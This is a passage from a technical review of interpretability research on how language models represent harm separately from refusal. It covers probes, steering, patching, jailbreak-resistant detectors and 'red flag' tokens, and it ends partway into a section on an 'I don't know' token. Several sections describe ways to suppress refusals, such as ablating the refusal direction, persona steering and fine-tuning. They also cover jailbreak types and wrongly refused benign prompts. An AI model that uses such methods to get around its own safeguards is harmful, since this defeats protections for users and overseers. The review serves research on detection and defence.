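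Whether a token is faithful depends on whether it is supposed to reflect the model's decision ("this reply will be a refusal") or its belief ("this request is harmful"). "Belief" here means only that researchers can read the property from the model's activations and, in the better experiments, that changing those activations changes the model's answers about the property. If the harm signal is high but the reply to a request for bomb instructions opens with "Sure", that word does not reflect the belief, though it may reflect the decision.

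Readers often cannot tell from a reply alone whether the model recognised the harm. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), an audit of models that take both images and text, sorts replies into four kinds. In a genuine refusal, the model declines and shows that it recognised the hazard, while in a blind refusal it declines with no sign of recognition. In informed compliance, the model recognises the hazard and helps anyway. In deflection, it misses the hazard and still answers, for example by taking an ambiguous request in its innocent sense. An AI judge assigns these labels from the text, so it misses any recognition that is present only in the model's activations.

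According to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), refusal rates cannot show whether an unusual prompt format has damaged the model's representation of harm or only the model's use of it. The difference matters in practice because more or better safety data would help in the first case, while repairing the step that turns recognition into refusal would help in the second. The researchers tried to distinguish the two cases with a probe but withdrew the attempt because the probe was not reliable enough.

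### Harm at the end of the instruction, refusal at the end of the prompt

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared two positions in the prompt, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. The second is the decision position, and it comes after the fixed formatting tokens that close the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful instructions when these formatting tokens were missing. This suggested that part of the refusal decision forms on those tokens, even though the model has already read the entire instruction by then.

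To separate harm from refusal, Zhao and colleagues also collected the model's mistakes, namely harmful instructions it had accepted and harmless ones it had refused. They averaged the states for refused harmful instructions to get one cluster centre, c₁, and the states for accepted harmless instructions to get another, c₂. Then they checked which centre each mistake was closer to. One of their measures for a state h was

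s(h) = cos(h, c₁) − cos(h, c₂)

A positive value places the state closer to the refused harmful instructions. The table shows where each group fell.

| Instruction | End of the instruction | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | Harmful cluster (by construction) | Refused cluster (by construction) |
| Harmless, accepted | Harmless cluster (by construction) | Accepted cluster (by construction) |
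| Harmful, accepted | Closer to the harmful cluster | Closer to the accepted cluster |
| Harmless, refused | Closer to the harmless cluster | Closer to the refused cluster |

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* finds that hidden states at the last token of the instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, even when the model accepts a harmful instruction or refuses a harmless one, while those at the last token of the prompt cluster by whether the model refuses. The paper also tests the other formatting tokens and a few tokens just before them. Only the last token of the instruction grouped accepted harmful instructions with other harmful ones, and refused harmless instructions with other harmless ones, in every model.

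The pattern at the end of the prompt is the less surprising of the two because the model computes its first word there, so its late-layer states have to differ depending on whether that word will be "Sorry" or "Sure". Zhao and colleagues also raised a counterargument to their own reading, that the states at the end of the prompt might still encode harmfulness and the model might have misclassified these instructions. Its mistakes would then be errors in recognising harm, and there would be no separate refusal signal. Clustering can't rule this out, so they used steering.

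### The reply inversion test

The *harmfulness direction* is the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters at the end of the instruction. Zhao and colleagues report that in Llama 2 its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1. But adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless instructions, so the refusal rate does not show that they have different effects.

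The reply inversion test separates recognising harm from refusing by asking the model about harm directly. Zhao and colleagues restated the request as something a user wants, then asked whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual pattern, because a harmful request now calls for a word of agreement and a harmless one for a word of refusal. The results for their examples, a cake and a bomb, are below.

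| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Steering the model along the harmfulness direction can flip its answer either way. Adding the refusal direction leaves its answer about the cake at "No". Zhao and colleagues concluded that the refusal direction triggers words of refusal without reversing the model's judgement of harm.

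In the bomb example, adding the refusal direction did change the answer about harm, from "Certainly" to "No". It is much more likely that the direction favoured the word "No" whatever the question than that it made the model judge the bomb harmless. This makes the cake example hard to interpret, because the push towards "No" could have hidden any increase in the harm signal. Neutral answer labels such as A and B, swapped between trials, would avoid this problem. The test is therefore good evidence that the harmfulness direction influences answers about harm and that the two directions have different effects, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change the judgement of harm.

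A later replication had mixed results. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) steered two newer models along a harmfulness direction, which flipped 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's judgements and, at first, 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's. None of Llama's judgements flipped in a stricter run that matched the size of the steering vectors and included a random direction as a control, and the harmfulness direction even moved its answers towards "safe". Evidence from several models therefore supports a causal role for the direction, but the effect does not hold in every model and set-up.

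The test also shows that the model's first word does not have to indicate a decision, since adding the question makes it a word about harm instead. A developer who wants to know what a model represents about a request may do better to ask the model directly than to infer it from whether the model refuses.

### Detecting harm that the first word does not show

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally lowered the refusal signal, but the harm signal stayed high for some kinds, which suggests that those kinds don't work by hiding the harm from the model. On those prompts, the first word indicates that the model will answer, but its internal state at the end of the instruction resembles its state for a harmful request that it refuses.

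Zhao and colleagues used this finding to build a detector called *Latent Guard*. It classifies a prompt by whether the model's internal state at the end of the instruction is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster, so it needs no second model. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta fine-tuned to flag unsafe content. On prompts that use persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, Latent Guard was 75% accurate and Llama Guard 17.8%. This was one of Latent Guard's best results, and over the full range of jailbreaks they describe the two as comparable, with Latent Guard sometimes ahead. Latent Guard was also good at recognising harmless prompts that the model had wrongly refused, so it did not catch the persuasion prompts by flagging nearly everything.

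Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, which reversed the refusals but left the harm signal largely intact. After this training, the first word of a response would be a much worse guide to whether the request is harmful, but a detector that reads the harm signal at the end of the instruction could still work. *HARC* (2026), covered in a later section, takes the opposite approach and trains models to tie the harm and refusal directions together.

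*SafeDepth* (2026) indicates how often a model recognises harm without refusing. It trained a separate linear probe at each layer on the state of the last input token. At layer 16, the probe separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.946. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 scored on the dangerous side at layer 20 and still received a harmful answer. Because these probes read the end of the input, they show that information about harm can remain after the instruction. Zhao and colleagues' two positions therefore differ in what dominates the state.

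Both results could partly reflect alarming words in the prompts. The harmless prompts that were wrongly refused in Zhao and colleagues' study are some evidence against this. Such prompts often contain alarming words, which is a common reason models refuse them, yet the internal states they produced were closer to the harmless cluster. A text-only baseline would be the proper check.

### How much of what the model represents reaches the decision

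A model could recognise many kinds of wrong in a request, such as cruelty, unfairness or dishonesty, but base its refusals on only one of them. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in four open models: OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the last of which reasons before it answers.

The work begins with how much the decision position can carry. A state there has thousands of entries, but they might vary together along only a few directions. The *participation ratio* estimates how many directions the states really use:

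PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance of the states along their i-th principal component. If ten components have equal variance and the rest have none, PR is 10. If one component has nearly all the variance, PR is close to 1. The four models had PR values between 8.6 and 14.7 at the decision position, and the first three had values above 33 at positions inside the text of the request. The last state before the reply therefore has only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, and much of what the model represents about the request is absent from it.

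Reblitz-Richardson then computed two directions at this position. One separates states before a refusal from those before an answer, and the other separates states before a moral approval from those before a disapproval. Their cosine similarity was 0.10 in OLMo, 0.08 in Llama and 0.32 in Qwen. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the low values in OLMo and Llama as active separation between refusing and judging, which seems too strong. Two random directions in 15 dimensions have a cosine between −0.10 and 0.10 almost 30% of the time, so the OLMo value is also what one would expect from unrelated directions. The Qwen result is weaker evidence still, because it depends on how one rescales the activations.

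Perpendicular directions could still depend on the same information from earlier positions. To find out, Reblitz-Richardson ran a patching experiment on OLMo-3, the paper's main causal result. It uses pairs of requests with similar wording and opposite moral status, such as planning how to embezzle an employer's funds and planning how to handle them honestly. The experiment copies activations from the run on one request into the run on the other, and measures how far the state at the decision position moves along the refusal direction and along the judgement direction. It then repeats the copy but restricts it to the top k directions of a subspace that encodes moral content:

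R(k) = (movement with k directions copied) / (movement with everything copied)

| Directions copied (k) | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(k) for moral judgement | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| R(k) for refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Copying more moral content kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about 0.25. Copying only the harmfulness direction had an effect of 0.33 on refusal, slightly more than any of the moral subspaces. Copying random directions had almost no effect. Reblitz-Richardson concluded that refusal in OLMo depends on perceived harm and not on most of the moral content that affects judgement.

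The result has several weaknesses, most of which the paper acknowledges. It rests on 42 pairs from one model. A related measure of the gap between judgement and refusal was 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.39, so the gap could be zero, and settling the question would take about 140 pairs. The experiment measured changes in internal signals, and OLMo rarely refused this kind of request anyway (about 17% at the highest severity). If the harmfulness direction accounts for a third of the effect on refusal, the experiment leaves the other two thirds unexplained, so "refusal depends on harm" is only a partial description even for OLMo.

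A separate ablation complicates the claim that refusal and judgement are independent. Removing the judgement direction at one layer raised OLMo's refusals from 62 to 74 out of 100 harmful requests, while removing any of five random directions had no effect on refusals. Two directions can be almost perpendicular and still interact, as Wollschläger and colleagues also found for refusal directions.

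The other models differ from OLMo and from each other.

| Model | Effective dimensions at the decision position | What refusal depends on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 14.7 | Mainly harm, so far as identified | Causal: patching, 42 pairs |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | Broad moral content | Patching at one chosen layer |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | More than the harmfulness direction, otherwise unclear | Patching, 19 pairs |
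| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.8 | Harm | Correlation only |

In Llama, the moral subspace accounted for 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, so refusal seems to use the same broad content as judgement. Consistent with this, removing the refusal direction cut Llama's accuracy on moral questions from 75% to 60%, but had no clear effect on accuracy in OLMo or Qwen. However, the subspace values come from layer 12, where the contrast with OLMo is smaller because OLMo's values are 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement. Refusal also seems to be determined early in Llama. When Reblitz-Richardson replaced harmful content with harmless content between layers 8 and 14, the refusal signal fell, but the same swap at layer 16 had no reliable effect.

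For GPT-OSS, Reblitz-Richardson measured only how closely the refusal direction aligns with harm. During the model's reasoning, the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with the harmfulness direction and 0.13 with the remaining moral content. At the end of the instruction, the cosine with the harmfulness direction was 0.977, but the two directions there come from overlapping sets of prompts, so a high value was almost guaranteed. The behavioural results are more informative. Inserting an argument that the request was harmful into the model's reasoning made it refuse all seven benign requests tested. Inserting the opposite argument made it answer six of ten requests it had refused, and five of ten when repeated. The model's decision could therefore still change after it had read the prompt.

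### Where the gap between recognition and refusal opens

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, looked for the components that turn recognition into refusal. They compared 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each pair consists of a base model, trained only to predict text, and its chat version. For recognition, they trained probes to detect harmful prompts from what each attention or MLP step adds to the residual stream. For refusal, they applied the output matrix to the state before and after each step and computed

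refusal evidence = log Σ exp(z_r) − log Σ exp(z_c)

where r runs over a list of refusal words and c over a list of compliance words. This is the logit difference between [refuse] and [respond] from the first section, extended from two tokens to two lists. It therefore tracks how the odds of the decision token build up layer by layer.

Probes could read harm more easily from attention steps than from MLP steps in all 36 models, especially in early layers, but the MLP steps did more to raise the refusal evidence on harmful prompts. Chat training strengthened this MLP contribution in all 18 pairs of base and chat models and shifted it to later layers, with the median share from the last quarter of the network rising from 23% to 64%. Chat training did not systematically make harm easier to read, because the base models already represented it well. This helps to explain why Zhao and colleagues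 could reverse refusals by fine-tuning without erasing the harm signal. Much of that signal probably comes from ordinary text prediction, and chat training mainly builds the link from it to the first word of the reply.

Weng and colleagues tested the link by copying attention outputs from a harmful prompt into the run on a matched benign one, or the reverse, which shifted the refusal evidence. They then restored the original MLP outputs in selected later layers. For the two copying directions, this removed 65% and 69% of the shift in Qwen3-8B and 82% and 87% in Gemma4-12B, but only 19% and 11% in Qwen3.5-9B. On separate prompts in three models, restoring attention outputs at the same layers removed much less of the shift than restoring MLP outputs, and in two of the models it enlarged the shift. Restoring MLP outputs in randomly chosen later layers also removed between 30% and 84% of the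 shift, so the effect is spread over many layers rather than confined to one small circuit.

The replies changed with the signal in some models. Gemma4-12B refused 14 of 100 benign prompts normally, 58 after the attention patch and 16 once the MLP outputs were restored. Qwen3.5-9B refused 29 both before and after the patch. This is causal evidence that an upstream harm signal affects both the odds of the first word and the reply, but the effect varies widely in strength between models.

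Weng and colleagues' results also qualify two of Zhao and colleagues' claims. First, the harm signal does not persist under every jailbreak. In three models, the most successful type of attack they tested had the lowest recognition scores, while other types left recognition higher but the refusal evidence weak. Second, benign prompts that a model wrongly refused had higher recognition scores than benign prompts it answered, though lower than typical harmful ones, whereas Zhao and colleagues had grouped such prompts with the harmless ones.

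These findings are compatible, because a nearest-cluster test ignores how close a state is to the boundary. Suppose ordinary benign prompts score 0 on a harm scale, typical harmful ones score 1, and a wrongly refused benign prompt scores 0.4. The refused prompt is closer to the harmless cluster but still scores higher than ordinary benign prompts. A model that refuses everything above 0.3 would refuse it without needing a separate refusal signal. Many wrong refusals could therefore reflect a low threshold on one signal. The same threshold cannot explain why a model answers a harmful request that scores 0.6, so answered harmful requests with a high harm signal are stronger evidence that recognition and refusal are separable.

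*HARC* reports that the similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions changes with depth, and that in Llama-3.1-8B they diverge most in the late layers. The overall structure recurred in five model families. A signal read halfway through the network may therefore match the harm signal but differ from the refusal signal that determines the first word.

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) showed that a late intervention can block a refusal. They extracted a compliant-persona direction by contrasting prompts that told the model to be compliant with prompts that told it not to be. Adding this direction at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B cut refusals from 97.4% to 1.6% on 313 harmful prompts. The persona and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only −0.18, so adding the persona direction does not simply cancel the refusal direction.

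Zhong and Li's main evidence is that removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored refusals to 96.8%, while removing a random direction at layer 22 restored none. But they had just added the persona direction at layer 20, so removing it there largely undoes the addition. Removal at later layers is a better test. It restored refusals to 85.9% at layer 22 and 49.8% at layer 24, which suggests that most of the suppression happens after layer 22. Refusals stayed at 2.6% when Zhong and Li added the refusal direction back at layer 14 but rose to 42.8% when they added it at layer 22, which also supports a late effect.

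Zhong and Li conclude that the steered model computes a refusal but fails to express it. For the first word, part of this is true by design, because steering at layer 20 cannot change what earlier layers have computed. A probe at layer 15 would give the same result with and without steering, even though the replies differ completely. More than half of Llama's steered replies were also incoherent, so in many cases the model did not clearly decide to help. Qwen2.5-7B showed a smaller drop, from 69.0% to 31.9%, and Zhong and Li did not test larger models or reasoning models.

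Reasoning models add a stage between recognising harm and answering. In six reasoning models, Weng and colleagues could still detect harm recognition during the reasoning, but evidence of refusal stayed weak until just before the visible answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that holding the reasoning text constant greatly reduced the variation in whether a model refused. In models trained on another model's reasoning, small differences in the opening sentence could determine whether the model refused. For reasoning models, the first token of the output is a poor decision token, and the first token after the reasoning is a better one.

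*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, distinguished three directions in the larger GPT-OSS-120B. A *harmful* vector captures how harmful a request appears before the model reasons about it, a *refusal* vector separates refusals from answers, and a *mismatch* vector encodes whether the reasoning fits the prompt. The refusal vector separated its cases best but was not the best one for changing the model's decisions, because steering along it sent the model into endless deliberation. Steering along the harmful vector shifted behaviour smoothly, though it somewhat reduced the model's abilities. Steering along the mismatch vector changed how far the model relied on its own reasoning, which made it either comply abruptly or doubt itself repeatedly.

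### Unfaithful token or partial decision

In these cases, the model represents a request as harmful but opens its reply with "Sure". The simplest explanation is that this first word is unfaithful, meaning that it conflicts with the model's decision. Alternatively, the word may accurately reflect the decision, but the decision uses only part of what the model represents. If the word is unfaithful, the rest of the reply should often go against it. If the word reflects the decision, the rest of the reply should follow it, and changes to the harm signal should affect the word only as far as the model uses that signal to decide.

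Most of the evidence favours the partial decision. Zhao and colleagues found that when a model answered a harmful request, its end-of-prompt state was close to those for other answered requests, so the signal nearest the output matched the behaviour. This alone is weak support, because the model computes its first word at that position. The patching by Weng and colleagues is stronger evidence. In Gemma4-12B and Qwen3-8B, one upstream change shifted both the odds of refusal words and the actual refusals, and restoring the MLP outputs reversed most of both effects. The reply inversion test also shows that models can often state the harm when the question calls for it. The failure in these cases is in the step from recognition to refusal, which comes before the first word.

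Reblitz-Richardson's results on OLMo support the same conclusion, but they are uncertain because they come from a single small experiment. They also suggest that models differ in how much of what they represent is reflected in their decision to refuse. If refusal in Llama does use broad moral content, a refusal from Llama reflects more of what the model represents than a refusal from OLMo.

The first word can also fail to match the model's decision. In one *SafeDepth* experiment, researchers copied the state from a harmful request into the run on a benign question about software vulnerabilities. The model opened with something like a refusal and then explained how developers could repair the vulnerabilities. An observer who logged only the opening would have counted a refusal. This mismatch came from an artificial intervention, but the ablated Qwen 72B in the first section also wrote "I cannot"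 and then gave the steps. Such cases count against behavioural agreement, regardless of what is known about the harm signal.

High average agreement between a model's decisions and its internal harm signal can hide the disagreements that matter. Suppose a model refuses 95% of 500 harmful requests and answers 95% of 500 harmless ones, while its harm signal separates the two groups perfectly. Its refusals then identify harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.95, which suggests that the decisions and the signal agree closely. But they disagree on all 50 mistakes. A safety team would most want to find the 25 harmful requests the model answered, and the first word of the response does not distinguish these from the harmless requests it answered.

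A [refuse] token trained only on examples of refusing and answering would probably have the same limitation, because that training does not require the model to report harm. To get a report of what the model believes, developers would have to train a separate token on whether the content is harmful, including cases where the model goes on to answer.

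## Red flag tokens that mark harmful text during generation

Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, trained a model to emit roughly this kind of token, which they call a *red flag token*. The model can emit it at any point in a harmful answer and then continues as if the token were not there. The company running the model monitors the token's probability, removes the token from the text and can withhold the answer before the user sees it.

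Xhonneux and colleagues wanted a token that marks a concept, harmfulness, without changing the model's behaviour. By contrast, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained [refuse] to signal an action, and the rest of the reply follows from it. Xhonneux and colleagues also discuss two designs from 2024 that differ from theirs. Self-Guard tags each answer as harmful or harmless, but only at the end. Yiming Zhang and colleagues train the model to emit a reset token and then refuse, so that token also signals an action.

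### The three parts of the loss

The training data consist of harmful requests with harmful answers and benign requests with benign answers. For each harmful answer, the procedure picks a random position i and inserts the flag there. If P is the model in training and P₀ is a frozen copy of the original, the loss is

loss = 3 · L_flag + 1 · D_after + 8 · D_benign

L_flag = −Σ log P(flag | harmful request, answer before position j), summed over j from k to i

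D_after = KL( P(rest of answer | request, start of answer, flag) ‖ P₀(rest of answer | request, start of answer) )

D_benign = KL( P(benign answer | benign request) ‖ P₀(benign answer | benign request) )

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) log( P(t) / Q(t) )

It is zero when P and Q are identical, and it grows quickly when P gives substantial probability to tokens that are very unlikely under Q.

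L_flag is a cross-entropy term that raises the flag's probability at every position from k to i of a harmful answer. Without it, nothing would connect the token to harm, and the model could satisfy the rest of the loss by barely changing. Xhonneux and colleagues applied L_flag only to the flag, not to the harmful words around it, because ordinary fine-tuning on flagged harmful answers would also teach the model to write such answers.

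D_after compares the model's continuation after the flag with what the original model would have written without the flag. Without this term, an unfamiliar token in the middle of a sentence could disrupt the answer, or the model could learn to change what it writes after the flag. Because D_after trains the model to continue as if the flag were absent, a flag that correctly marks text as harmful is unlikely to have caused the harm, unlike [refuse], which can cause the refusal it indicates.

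In a randomly chosen half of the training cases, Xhonneux and colleagues masked the request and the part of the answer before the flag, so later positions could attend only to the flag and the text after it. They did this to make the flag carry information about the harmful content. Later text may therefore depend on the flag, even though that text's wording is supposed to stay the same.

D_benign keeps the model close to the original on benign requests, which preserves its general abilities. It also supplies the only negative examples for the flag. L_flag covers only harmful answers, so without D_benign, training could minimise L_flag by making the flag highly probable everywhere. The flag is a reserved vocabulary entry that the original model never uses. If the original gave it a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ at one position in a benign answer, raising this to 0.001 would add about 0.015 to the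 divergence there, while raising it to 0.5 would add about 10.8.

Training therefore ties the token to whatever best separates the harmful training answers from the benign ones, which may partly be their topics or vocabulary. Xhonneux and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the flag and harmfulness depends on the data. A text-only baseline would help here too.

### A flag on the request or on the answer

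The random position i comes from a geometric distribution, which favours early positions. Xhonneux and colleagues tried applying L_flag only at position i, but got better results applying it at every position up to i. The disadvantage is that when k is zero, training also rewards a flag immediately after the request. They found that this pushes the model to judge the request and also makes the flag more probable in refusals.

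A flag on a refusal is a false alarm if the token is meant to mark harmful answers, but correct if it is meant to mark harmful requests. To limit such false alarms, Xhonneux and colleagues started L_flag at least k tokens into the answer. They set k to 16 for Mistral v3 and to zero for Phi-3.5. For Llama 3.2 3B, one version of the paper lists 16 and another lists zero. The flag token may therefore depend more on the request in Phi-3.5 and more on the answer in Mistral v3.

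### Why the thresholds are so low

Xhonneux and colleagues read the red flag token's probability at every step instead of waiting for the model to emit it. They count an answer as flagged once that probability exceeds 0.001 for Llama and Phi-3.5, or 0.01 for Mistral.

Sampling would miss many flags at probabilities this low. If the flag had a probability of 0.001 at each of 100 positions, the model would emit it at least once in only about 10% of answers. At a probability of 0.01, it would do so in about 63%. A system that always picks the most probable token would never emit the flag. Reading the probability also works when a user supplies the opening words of the answer. The model cannot emit a flag among those words, but the operator can still check the flag's probability at each position.

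Xhonneux and colleagues describe the alternative of adding a constant b to the flag's logit. This multiplies the flag's odds by exp(b), so a b of 6.9 would raise its probability from 0.001 to 0.5. They chose thresholds because these worked well and were simpler to apply.

The probability a model assigns to the flag token can rank answers well without being calibrated. For example, a probability of 0.001 is useful if benign text scores much lower, say 10⁻⁸, even though it does not mean that the text has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful. The probability can also have informational agreement with an internal harm signal even if the model hardly ever emits the token.

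Checking every position also gives the detector many chances to raise a false alarm. If each position in a benign answer had an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, 26% of 300-token answers would trigger a false alarm. The real share would probably be lower because neighbouring positions are not independent, but an operator still has to measure false alarms per answer rather than per token.

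### Tests on three small models

Xhonneux and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral v3 and Phi-3.5 on harmful requests from the training set of the HarmBench benchmark, with 32 harmful answers to each. Chat models normally refuse such requests, so the researchers obtained the answers by ablating the refusal direction. They also used 5,000 benign examples from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. They trained the models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of additions to them.

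The test set had 159 harmful HarmBench requests and 159 benign ones. Forty of the benign requests imitated HarmBench's phrasing, which helps check whether the flag responds to phrasing alone. A defence counted as successful if either GPT-4o judged that the model had refused or the flag's probability exceeded the threshold. This measure is sensible for an operator, who can block the answer either way, but it is less informative about the token because a model that refused everything would score perfectly without ever raising a flag.

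Xhonneux and colleagues report that the training barely changed the text the models write and preserved their usefulness, which they measured with benign prompts and three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They also stored the flag training as a separate LoRA module and added it to a Llama model that they had fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. The fine-tuning had raised accuracy from 24.1% to 61.0%. Accuracy was 62.2% with the module added once and 59.4% with it added twice, so the model kept nearly all of that gain.

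They also added the module to models that an attacker had fine-tuned to answer harmful requests, and it restored a significant part of the lost protection. This would be expected if the flag depends on the harm signal, which largely survived such fine-tuning in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. However, there was still a trade-off, because applying the module more strongly or lowering the threshold also affects benign use.

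The training data contained only single exchanges, with flags mostly near the start of the answer. To test whether the model had merely learned to emit the flag at that position, Xhonneux and colleagues added a harmful request to the end of benign multi-turn conversations. In one example, the user asks about a strike and a Californian climate law, then how to build a bomb. The flag's probability stayed low during the benign answers and rose sharply when the harmful text began. The rise was no weaker in longer conversations.

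This is good evidence that the flag responds to content and not only to position. The test was easy in one respect, because the topic changes abruptly and the new one is full of alarming words. A conversation that becomes harmful gradually, through steps that each look innocent, would be a harder test. The low values also apply only to the model's own turns. Neither KL term covers user text, so an operator would have little reason to trust the flag's probability there.

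Xhonneux and colleagues released the paper on 22 February 2025 and revised it on 5 March. An early version appeared at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025 as *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Detection with Red Flag Tokens*. The versions differ in the offset for Llama and in some of their stress tests. One version adds that the flag gives only limited protection against attacks that exploit full access to the model's weights, although the trained models still did considerably better than the originals. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, such attacks circumvent the link between harmful text and the flag.

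### Why a token at the first position detects less

For comparison, Xhonneux and colleagues trained a version with the flag always at the first position of the answer. Like [refuse], this flag comes first, but it marks a harmful answer rather than a refusal. They found the fixed position much less effective at detecting harm.

A likely reason is that a token at the first position can depend only on the request, while a later one can also depend on what the model has already written. *HARC* provides evidence that the model's answer adds information. It extends the harmfulness and refusal directions to the answer, using activations averaged over the answer's first 32 tokens. The harmfulness direction is the difference in these activations between harmful and benign answers, and the refusal direction is the difference between refusals and harmful answers. The table summarises the results for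 three kinds of successful jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Kind of jailbreak | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the model a persona | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewords the request | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
| Hides the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

For the second and third kinds of jailbreak, a token at the first position would have little harm signal to draw on, but the signal returns by the time the model is writing the answer. *HARC* measured each kind at the position in the answer where its signals peaked, so the recovery may look stronger than it would at a typical position. The models also had no red flag token, so the results show that the information is available during the answer, but not that a red flag token would depend on it.

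The two versions that Xhonneux and colleagues compared differ in more than the flag's position. They trained the fixed-position version with cross-entropy on the harmful and benign answers themselves, but trained the movable flag with the two KL terms. The movable flag also has a chance to exceed its threshold at every position. To isolate the effect of position, one would train both versions with the same KL terms and set their thresholds to give the same rate of false alarms per answer.

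### Removing the refusal direction

Ablating the refusal direction tests whether the flag depends on the same internal signal as refusal. If it does, the ablation should suppress both. Xhonneux and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and position and checked whether the model still flagged harmful answers. They included this as a test of the method's limits, because an attacker who can edit activations can also ignore the flag.

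In the early 2025 version, the flag still worked on Llama 3.2 3B despite the ablation, but it failed on Mistral and Phi-3.5. If Llama's minimum offset was 16, as that version states, the offset does not explain the difference, because Mistral's was also 16.

The Llama result suggests that the flag can exceed its threshold without the direction that ablation removes. If so, refusal and the flag depend on at least partly different computations. This independence is desirable for a red flag token, which should mark harm whether or not the model refuses, but a [refuse] token that stayed the same while the model stopped refusing would be a poor monitor.

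However, the ablation may have been incomplete. Arditi and colleagues removed nearly all refusals this way, but some later attempts left more in place. Reblitz-Richardson found that removing one direction ended refusals in OLMo and Qwen but only reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 90% to 47.5%. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), ablation reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. If some of the refusal signal survived in Llama 3.2 3B, it could have helped trigger the flag. Any remaining refusals would also have counted as successful defences.

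The failures on Mistral and Phi-3.5 show that the ablation disrupted something the flag depended on in those models. The wording of the answers probably didn't cause the failures, because the harmful answers in the training data also came from ablated models. But the refusal direction was intact when the models processed those answers during training. They could therefore have learned to use that direction to predict the flag, and lost the signal when it was removed.

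Even so, this would not prove that the flag reflects refusal instead of harm, because the usual refusal direction may also contain part of the harm signal. *HARC* found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B are closest together around layer 12. Ablating the refusal direction at every layer would thus also remove some of the harm signal in the middle of the network, and later layers would receive less of it. How much is lost probably varies between models. After Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3, a probe could still read moral content with 100% accuracy. Moral content is broader than harm, so this shows only that ablation can leave related information intact.

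There is also a more direct way for the ablation to lower the flag's probability. Let w be the flag's output vector, h the final state and r̂ the refusal direction scaled to length one. Ignoring the final rescaling, removing the direction from h changes the flag's logit from w · h to

w · h − (w · r̂)(r̂ · h)

If w points partly along r̂, the logit falls whenever an answer activates the refusal direction, even if the model still represents the harm. A researcher could check for this alignment by computing w · r̂ from the trained model.

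The different thresholds make the three models hard to compare. For example, ablation might lower the flag's probability from 0.20 to 0.002 in one model and from 0.02 to 0.008 in another. If their thresholds are 0.001 and 0.01, the flag survives in the first model and fails in the second. But the log-odds fall by 4.8 in the first and only 0.9 in the second, so the flag that survives depends much more on the refusal direction. The results for Llama, Mistral and Phi-3.5 could contain a similar reversal.

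A better test would hold the text constant, because ablation changes what the model writes, and an ablated model may produce confused or evasive text that should not be flagged. A researcher could give the model the same harmful answer with and without the ablation and record the flag's log-odds at every position. Random directions would again serve as a control. Ablating the harmfulness direction measured during the answer would show whether the flag depends more on harm or on refusal. Adding each direction while the model processes a benign answer would test whether either direction is enough to raise the flag.

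## Tokens for "I don't know" and internal signs of error

The training labels for [refuse] and the red flag token come from datasets in which someone has already sorted the requests or answers into groups. A token for "I don't know" can instead take its labels from the model's own mistakes. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) introduced such a token, [IDK], in *I Don't Know* and trained it on ordinary text without annotation. A probe for correctness is trained on nearly the same label, whether the model got something right, so the two signals should be easy to compare.

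### How training moves probability to [IDK]

A language model normally learns to predict the next token of a text from a target of 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. Cohen and colleagues changed this target wherever the model's top guess is wrong. They took a share λ from the correct token and gave it to [IDK]:

loss = −(1 − λ) log P(correct) − λ log P([IDK])

λ = Π · (1 − P(correct) / P(top guess))

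They set the cap Π to 0.5. If the top guess is correct, λ is zero and the loss is the usual loss plus a penalty, −log(1 − P([IDK])), which discourages needless use of the token.

The table applies the formula to "The capital of Australia is", with invented probabilities.

| P(Canberra) | Top guess | λ | Target for Canberra | Target for [IDK] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Canberra, 0.45 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
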